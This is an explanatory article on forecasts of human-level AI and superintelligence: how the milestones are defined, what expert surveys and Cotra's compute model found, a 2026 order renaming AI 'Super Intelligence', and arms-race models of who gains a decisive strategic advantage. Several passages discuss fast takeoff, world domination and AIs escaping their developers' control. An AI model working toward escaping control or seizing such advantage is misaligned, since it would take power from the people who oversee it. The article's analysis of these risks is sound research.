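# When human-level AI and superintelligence will arrive, and whether America must get there first

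## What is being forecast, and what it would mean to be first

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to replace the researchers who build them. Companies, survey researchers, forecasting panels and independent modellers all publish such estimates, and their dates range from 2027 to well past the middle of the century. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about how fast AI is improving, but much of it arises because the forecasts are for different events. The dates also matter to governments. American officials speak of a race with China, and some writers on AI argue that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate all the others.

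### The milestones

The most familiar term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive work. Some forecasters use more demanding definitions than others, so a date for AGI is of little use without its definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a test based on the work people are paid to do. Other definitions are based on the range of mental tasks a person can do, paid or unpaid.

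Surveys of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and later rounds kept that definition. Under the full wording, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces, respondents should ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and should "[t]hink feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could thus exist for years before most employers bought it.

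Small changes in the question can shift the answer by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a 2023 survey that gave even odds of HLMI by 2047. The survey also asked about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could take over every occupation. The median answer was 2116, as the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, pointed out in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The two answers are nearly seventy years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too.

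Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive field. The AI Futures Project defines "far" as twice the gap between the median professional in a field and the best human in it. It is unclear how anyone would measure that gap in fields such as law or diplomacy, but the definition at least rules out a system that is only slightly better than the experts.

The same group tracks milestones on the way there. Its superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is a system that can take over AI research completely. Besides coding ability, this requires what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, at the level of the top human researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) test for this by asking whether a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on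 AI alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is a broader milestone, a system that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which Lifland and colleagues describe as the ability to automate all white-collar work.

AI research is singled out because of recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds the next generation faster. A company with an SAR could set it to work on building a TED-AI. According to the AI Futures Project, whether the process keeps accelerating depends on whether AI gets better at finding new ideas faster than they become harder to find as the easy ones run out. As an invented example, suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes twelve months. If every later doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a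 half years. If each takes a quarter longer instead, ten take 33 years. In the group's own simulations, the results range from superintelligence arriving a few months after an SAR to progress stalling until more computing power arrives.

Recursive self-improvement may not begin on a single day. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, treats it as a gradual change but still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun in earnest, with people less and less involved and progress expected to keep accelerating.

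### One imagined system, five verdicts

Suppose a company trains a system named Tern. It writes all of the company's code and chooses experiments as well as the best human researcher, and the managers would rather keep Tern than hire the field's best people to work without AI. But Tern is poor with images. It misses tumours on scans that a good radiologist would catch, and it misreads engineering drawings. It has no body, and it costs $300 an hour to run, which is cheap for research but far too expensive for answering customers' emails.

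| Definition | Does Tern meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | Yes | The company prefers it to the best human researchers working without AI |
| TED-AI | No | Top radiologists and engineers still beat it |
| HLMI | No | It cannot do physical tasks, and it costs more than a clerk |
| AGI in OpenAI's wording | Arguable | The answer depends on whether the work it does better makes up most of what the economy values |
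| Superintelligence | No | It lacks a large lead over the best humans across fields |

Two observers could agree on what Tern can do and still disagree about whether it has reached the milestone.

The definitions do not run neatly from less to more demanding either. If Tern's successor had excellent vision and expert skill in every office profession, it would be a TED-AI, but it would still fail the HLMI test because it could not lay bricks. Cheap machines that outdid ordinary workers at every task, including bricklaying, but still lost to the few best surgeons and mathematicians would count as HLMI on a natural reading of "human workers", though not as TED-AI.

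### How to read a date

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. Careful forecasters spread probability over many years, but headlines usually give only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The median is not necessarily the most likely year, and a forecaster with a median of 2032 thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by then.

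A median alone doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. In *AI Futures Model*, Eli Lifland's median forecast in December 2025 for the full automation of coding was mid-2032. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027, five years before the median, and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2085, more than fifty years after it. His model's own median was late 2030, but he chose a later date to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, so the published figure partly reflects his judgement. He has since shortened his forecast because of later evidence.

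A single sentence about a forecast often contains percentages that mean different things. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that opened in April 2026 and asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert, whose answer fell in the middle of the group, gave a 50% probability that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The 80% is the AI's success rate, and the 50% is the forecaster's confidence. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, and 2037 among the public.

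Some panels also forecast what their own members will say later. This spares the organisers from settling whether a vague event has happened, but it changes what the number means. In a result that readers discussed under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to judge, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first presented this predicted share of votes as a plain probability, and corrected the wording after a reader objected.

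The Forecasting Research Institute's median year for AGI is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which makes it earlier than an unconditional median. If a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving before 2100 and a 30% chance of arriving later or never, the conditional median is the year by which they give it a 35% chance of having arrived, rather than 50%.

| By the end of | Chance of AGI, all cases | Chance of AGI, given arrival before 2100 |
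|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 21% | 30% |
| 2045 | 35% | 50% |
| 2070 | 50% | 71% |
| 2099 | 70% | 100% |

The right-hand column is the middle column divided by 0.7. This forecaster's conditional median is 2045 and the unconditional median is 2070, a gap of 25 years even though both come from the same forecast. A forecaster who gave AGI only a 40% chance this century would have no unconditional median before 2100, but could still report a conditional median that made AGI sound close.

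The other common condition concerns policy. Lifland and colleagues expect an SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and they call for such a slowdown in the same post. Suppose someone gives an SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if companies or governments do, and thinks both courses equally likely. The overall chance is then 35%, so that person could honestly say both "probably in 2027, absent a slowdown" and "probably not in 2027". If a slowdown happened and no SAR arrived in 2027, this would not show that the conditional forecast was wrong, because its condition was not met.

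### What "first" could mean

People who believe America must be first argue that whoever first controls superintelligence will gain a lead so large that no rival can resist it. They conclude that the United States must get there before China.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Politicians usually describe the race less precisely. "America is going to win it", President Trump declared in July 2025, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Later that year, in the order launching the Genesis Mission (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* entry), he wrote of a "race for global technology dominance" in AI. Neither phrase specifies what counts as winning, and a country could come first in at least four ways.

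Being first could mean training the system before anyone else does. This would happen inside one company, perhaps months before the public hears of it. Most timelines are forecasts of when this will happen.

Being first to secure the system is harder. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file containing them has the model. The training recipe (the methods and settings that produced the model) can leak as well. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train an SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and maybe even the weights. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, Trump made it policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries" (Federal Register, 2026).

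A country could also be first to deploy AI widely, at home and abroad. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) argued that the United States must lead in "developing and deploying" AI so that fewer countries rely on adversaries' systems. This is a contest for customers and technical standards. A seller with the second-best model can do well if the price is right, and there is no point at which anyone wins permanently.

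Last, a country could be first to turn AI into military power. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says Order 14409 frames AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector. Even once a country has the AI, its armed forces have to buy and test systems built on it and train people to work with them, while its rival looks for countermeasures.

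Different countries can be first in these four senses. An American laboratory might train the first SAR in March, and Chinese hackers might steal the weights in April. Chinese firms might then sell cheaper services built on the copy to half the world, while neither army fielded anything new for two years. The first sentence of the claim requires a military lead, or something equally coercive. A forecast that an American company will train an SAR in a given year bears directly only on the training. All four senses also presuppose that the owner can control what it has built, and Lifland and colleagues do not think companies are on course to control an SAR.

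### "Super intelligence" in official documents

A change in American official vocabulary has made the word "superintelligence" unreliable since autumn 2026. On 29 September the White House published an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which the law firm Arnold & Porter identifies as number 14434 in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Section 2 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, public communications, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. Agencies need not alter earlier regulations, contracts or grants.

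Section 3 of the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, a broad category of machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. Trump had used the same definition for "AI" in an order of January 2025, as a note in Chapter 119 of that title shows, so the two terms cover the same systems. The definition sets no threshold that would separate superintelligence from other AI. A reader could still take the order's opening for an announcement, because Trump states there that the capabilities of frontier systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

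In *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the defence news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) called the campaign an attempt to rebrand AI "with an existing term of art". Trump's own explanation, on the day he signed, was that "we don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

The definition could still change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities in the order's opening. Arnold & Porter note that only Congress can enact one. The wording may also spread beyond government. Bloomberg reported that Trump expected the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, to make the term mandatory soon (The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence'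 term*, 2026). A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge in court. The White House has already applied the term to America.gov, which MeriTalk describes as a portal where people ask questions about government services in plain language.

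## How experts dated human-level AI before 2025

The argument for recursive self-improvement dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the war, imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not be built before 2000.

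His argument gives a reason to expect acceleration but little basis for estimating its speed. A better designer still has to wait for chips to arrive and experiments to finish. AI researchers have been divided about the argument. The 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* included a modern version, in which AI takes over nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Only 29% of respondents thought this version was more than 60% likely to be broadly correct, and half gave it a 40% chance or less.

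In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", but in 1985 they could do very little of it. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Simon could point to working programs that proved theorems and played board games, but he assumed that the same methods would extend to the rest of human work at a similar pace.

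Later forecasters tried to rely less on one person's intuition. Some surveyed many researchers, and others estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when someone could afford that much.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put the question to 549 people and got 170 replies. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. (They also called this machine HLMI, but their bar was lower than the one AI Impacts later set.)

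The largest group in their sample, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, which was unlikely to attract people who thought the goal hopeless. This group's median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to the hundred most cited authors in AI. Only 29 replied, and their median was 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists this kind of selection among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

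Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, tried to reduce the problem by sending a survey to every author she and her colleagues could reach who had published at leading machine-learning venues. They have run the survey four times with almost identical questions.

| Fieldwork | Responses analysed | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
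| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that interval. The date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, according to Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues (2025) in their peer-reviewed account of the 2023 round. AI Impacts had also widened its pool from two publication venues to six, so the two rounds surveyed somewhat different populations.

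AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2042 date was 21 months old by then, so it reflects nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

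### Who answered, and who did not

When 85% or 90% of the people invited to a survey don't reply, those who do may not be representative. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers with little interest in AI's dangers would be less likely to open the survey and would have answered it differently.

Grace has a fairly good reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she points out that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that her team paid respondents to attract people with no special interest, and that about 95% of those who answered one question in 2023 finished the survey. Earlier research would predict a response rate of around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. As her most direct check, she looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines.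 They gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else.

That check is about risk, though, and the evidence on whether the dates are biased is thinner and mixed. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond than average, and they expected HLMI sooner, so their under-representation makes the survey's dates too late. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented as well, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. If these researchers share their bosses' expectations of fast progress, this too makes the dates later. But people who believe the field has great potential are more likely to have made a career in it, which could make the dates too early.

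### Why the wording changed the answer by decades

AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half for the probability that HLMI would be feasible in 10, 20 and 40 years. To get the headline dates, analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, rather than taking the median answer. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve reached 50% in 2047.

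They averaged probabilities rather than years because a few respondents gave such enormous numbers of years that the mean was useless. The mean wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. But averaging probabilities can mislead too. If three people put the chance of some event by 2040 at 2%, 5% and 95%, the median is 5%, but the average is 34%, which is far from all three estimates.

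Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers from AI Impacts' 2023 survey and found that forecasts differed considerably depending on how the question was asked. Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 20 years, or 2043. Among those asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed dates, the median probability reached 50% only at 40 years, or 2063. AI Impacts had assigned respondents to the two versions at random, so the twenty-year gap comes from the form of the question.

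The gap between HLMI and the automation of every occupation is even larger, though it narrowed from 69 years in the 2023 survey to 56 in the 2024 one. The researchers who run the survey say they do not know why it is so large. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expected AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, and then go largely unused for generations.

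Some of the gap may come from how the survey introduces each question. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents consider several specific jobs, such as surgeon or truck driver. Thinking about a surgeon's work may make it easier to imagine one last profession that resists automation. The word "occupation" may also make people think about licensing, strikes and customers' preferences, although both questions include an instruction to ignore adoption. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested how much each contributes.

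The researchers had no settled belief about when machines will outperform people, since two nearly equivalent questions produced dates half a century apart. Adamczewski observes that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable. He instead treated both questions as versions of one and combined them with equal weight, using the median curve rather than the average. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Respondents still disagreed very widely. A quarter put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

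The combined date is not obviously better than 2047, since averaging two inconsistent answers does not make either more informed. But it does correct for the habit of quoting only the earlier date. Among the first 20 articles Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, Adamczewski found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the later one.

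### How the surveys have fared

It is too early to judge the HLMI dates, but some of the smaller predictions can now be checked. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023. Their forecast for mathematics was much less accurate. Their median date for AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics exam for American and Canadian undergraduates, was around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the top human score was 90.

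The same respondents who underestimated progress in language and mathematics overestimated it in at least one manual task. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could by then.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey, reports at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could, without help, build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model (adjust a trained model for a new purpose). Coding agents were doing this kind of work well before 2028, so these forecasts also look cautious.

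The direction of the revisions also suggests that the earlier forecasts were too late. New evidence should move a good forecaster's estimate earlier about as often as later, but the HLMI date moved earlier both times, by thirteen years and then by five. Two revisions are weak evidence, and respondents may have overreacted to the latest products each time. Later expert panels offer a better check because they score their members on shorter-range questions.

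### Cotra's compute model

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra took this to mean, roughly, software that could speed up world economic growth tenfold. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when a developer could afford it, rather than asking researchers for a date.

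Cotra first estimated how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer) training would take with the algorithms of 2020. No one had built such a system, so she used biology as a guide. The human brain might perform the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a person has lived for a billion seconds by about age 32, so learning what an adult knows might take 10²⁴ FLOP. At the high end, she estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors, back to the first animals with neurons, had performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

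Cotra put most of her probability between those figures, on estimates of the computation needed to train an artificial neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. That amount depends heavily on how long the system must work before it learns whether it has done well. A system predicting the next word gets feedback at once, but one running a company may have to wait years, so each lesson takes far more computation. She spread her probability over versions of the estimate with short, medium and long waits for feedback, and gave only 5% to the human-lifetime figure and 10% to the evolutionary one.

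A developer can train the system once

spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms ≥ FLOP required with 2020 algorithms.

Cotra expected all three terms on the left to grow. She assumed that better hardware would double the computation per dollar about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached about 1% of American GDP. She also limited how far hardware and algorithms could improve.

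A simplified version shows how the parts work together. It assumes that the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP, near the middle of her range, and that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. It also ignores the limits and assumes that hardware, algorithms and (from 2025) spending each double every two and a half years, so each grows fourfold in five years.

| Year | Largest training run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP bought | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Equivalent in 2020 FLOP |
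|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | $16 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 64 | 6.6 × 10³⁰ |
| 2045 | $256 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10³¹ | 1,024 | 2.7 × 10³⁴ |

The last column passes 10³⁵ in mid-2046, when the run would cost about $400 billion. Because the total grows 64-fold every five years, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than three years. Cotra could therefore be unsure of the requirement by many powers of ten and still produce a usable forecast. The limits matter at the upper end, however, because with the evolutionary figure of 10⁴¹, the same arithmetic gives 2063 and a training run costing $40 trillion, which nobody would pay for.

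Cotra's full calculation gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Those figures are close to survey results from the time, though she used a different method and milestone.

The best-known criticism is *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had compared computers with brains in 1988 and expected human-level machines by about 2010. Cotra's wide spread of estimates partly answers Yudkowsky's argument, since she did not claim that any single biological figure was right. But if the computation actually required is unrelated to any of those figures, a wide spread is of little use.

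### Her revision, and what the inputs show now

In August 2022, before ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her main reason was that she now thought a system able to automate AI research might be enough, because it could help build the rest, whereas in 2020 she had pictured one able to do a very broad range of work. Much of AI research is programming, where a system quickly finds out whether its code runs. This made the versions of her estimate that assumed quick feedback, and so less training compute, more plausible. She had also seen deep learning continue to improve as models grew, and she expected early commercial success to draw in more money and researchers, which her first model had left out.

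Researchers have since measured most of her inputs. Her hardware assumption has held up well. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), of the research group Epoch AI, found that the computation a dollar buys on graphics chips had doubled about every two and a half years. Her spending figure was a little high, since Cottier and colleagues (2024), also working with Epoch, projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, two years later than she had assumed.

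Cotra's largest error was about algorithmic progress. She had assumed that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance would halve every two to three years. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that it had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Changing only this figure to eight months in the simplified calculation brings the date forward from 2046 to about the end of 2033.

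That new date should be treated with some caution. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the savings may be smaller for skills that take months of feedback to learn. Reaching the requirement by 2033 would also need algorithms to become nearly two million times more efficient than in 2020, which is more than Cotra's limits allow for most of her estimates. No one yet knows whether 10³⁵ FLOP is close to the right requirement. OpenAI probably used more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train GPT-4, which exceeds the human-lifetime figure, and economic growth did not increase tenfold. Cotra was right to give that figure little weight, but we can't tell from GPT-4 which of the larger estimates, if any, is correct.

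## Arms-race theory and Cold War precedents before 2024

The early forecasters estimated when human-level AI would arrive, but not what its first owner could do with it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked whether one project could get far enough ahead of all the others to dictate the future. A year earlier, he co-wrote a short mathematical paper on how much safety competing teams would give up to be first. Supporters and opponents of an American race have both drawn on this work, and on what happened when the United States believed it was racing Germany and then the Soviet Union.

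### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom thought that whether a project could gain this decisive strategic advantage depended mainly on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will be far enough ahead. Bostrom looked at six technologies the superpowers competed over, including the atomic bomb, and found that the second country was between about one month and five years behind the first. *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, gives the usual gap as a few months to a few years. A rival that far behind could not catch up during a fast takeoff but could during a slow one.

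A small lead can also grow during the takeoff. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, human researchers double a system's ability every 18 months until the system contributes as much to its own improvement as they do. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and within 18 months the system is a thousand times more capable. On the same equations, a second project six months behind would have improved less than fourfold by then. If ability had kept doubling every 18 months, the six-month lead would have left the first project only 26% ahead. The equations can't hold for long, since they soon give infinite ability, and Bostrom didn't claim to know the real curve. But they show why people who expect a fast takeoff care so much about a lead of a few months.

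Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a reply to Grace's summary, thought such an advantage unlikely. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because their owners earn more by selling them than by hoarding them, and that a small group with better tools still does less research than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. One reader objected that the team would only have to overpower the world's armies, not outproduce its economy. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain in productivity would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

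Christiano's figure depends on the size of the team. By the same arithmetic, a project with $100 billion would need a hundredfold gain, and a country as rich as the United States would need a far smaller one. He also acknowledged that a single country or coalition might keep a technology to itself during a war. His argument is therefore more persuasive against a company taking over the world than against a superpower doing so.

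Kokotajlo (2019), later of the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project might gain such an advantage even in a slow takeoff. He put the chance that one would be able to at 30% or more, even if AI brought something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At ten times the speed, a six-month lead is equivalent to five years of ordinary progress.

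World domination is a very high bar, however. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats Leopold Aschenbrenner's later phrase "decisive economic and military advantage" as the same idea. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but still failed to get the governments it wanted. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years and did not give Washington control of the world. Grace's readers disagreed about whether it could have. One thought a few bombs would not have defeated a Soviet Union that had already survived losing much of its army and industry to Germany.

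### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

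Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With two teams, the expected payoff is

(chance of winning × own safety) + (1 − *e*) × (chance of losing × rival's safety).

Armstrong and colleagues solved for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. When each team knows the others' capability, the leader wins, and its safety equals its lead in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

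Suppose the leader's capability is 0.7, its rival's is 0.5, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival could overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 to the rival, and letting the leader win only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the leader has to lower its safety level to stay ahead. If the leader chooses 0.4, the rival would have to go below 0.2 to overtake, and it has no reason to, because letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The formula gives the same level, 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4.

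The leader thus wins with a 60% chance of disaster. Both teams would have been better off if it had won with full precautions, and neither has misjudged the danger. The same formula gives these chances of disaster for other gaps and levels of enmity:

| Gap in capability | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

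The paper's other results are averages over many possible races. Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, *μ*. When *μ* is low, teams differ little in capability, so cutting corners can easily decide the race.

They compared the case above with two others, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where no team knows even that. The last is the simplest to solve. If one of *n* teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now slightly more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*). If that exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

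With *μ* at 1.5, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In every race in the table, the danger rises with more enmity and with more teams. But adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

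Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that races are safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because a team that can't tell whether it is close to winning has less reason to take risks. In their abstract, they also claim that the danger grows the more teams know about each other. The table only partly supports that claim, because at the lower level of enmity, races are slightly safer when teams know everyone's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

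### How later models changed the results

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and each team makes a single choice and cannot choose to stop. The model also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) singles out the latter assumption. Later models relaxed these assumptions and often produced different results.

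Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the race. A state with a higher score is more likely to win but can still lose, and a quantity they call decisiveness determines how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, compared with 100% in Armstrong and colleagues' model. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. In one worked case with high enmity, this public knowledge was more dangerous than each state knowing only its own capability when decisiveness was above about 6, and safer when it was lower. The case for keeping capabilities secret from rivals therefore depends on decisiveness, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is difficult to measure.

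They also modeled a race in which the loser's precautions affect everyone's safety, as they might if both sides ran dangerous tests. This made the race riskier, because each side bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

Models disagree about whether a larger gap between the leader and the laggard makes a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a moderately hostile laggard holds back from a risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a larger gap raises the risk in this model when enmity is high, whereas in the 2013 model it always lowers the risk. *The IAEA Solution* describes a possible way to avoid such a race, a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. Under some conditions, both sides do better by keeping the pact than by breaking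 it.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race that lasts many rounds and assumes that a team that skips precautions endangers only itself. A careful team can then benefit when a careless one fails. The assumption about risk fits a faulty product better than an AI that escapes everyone's control.

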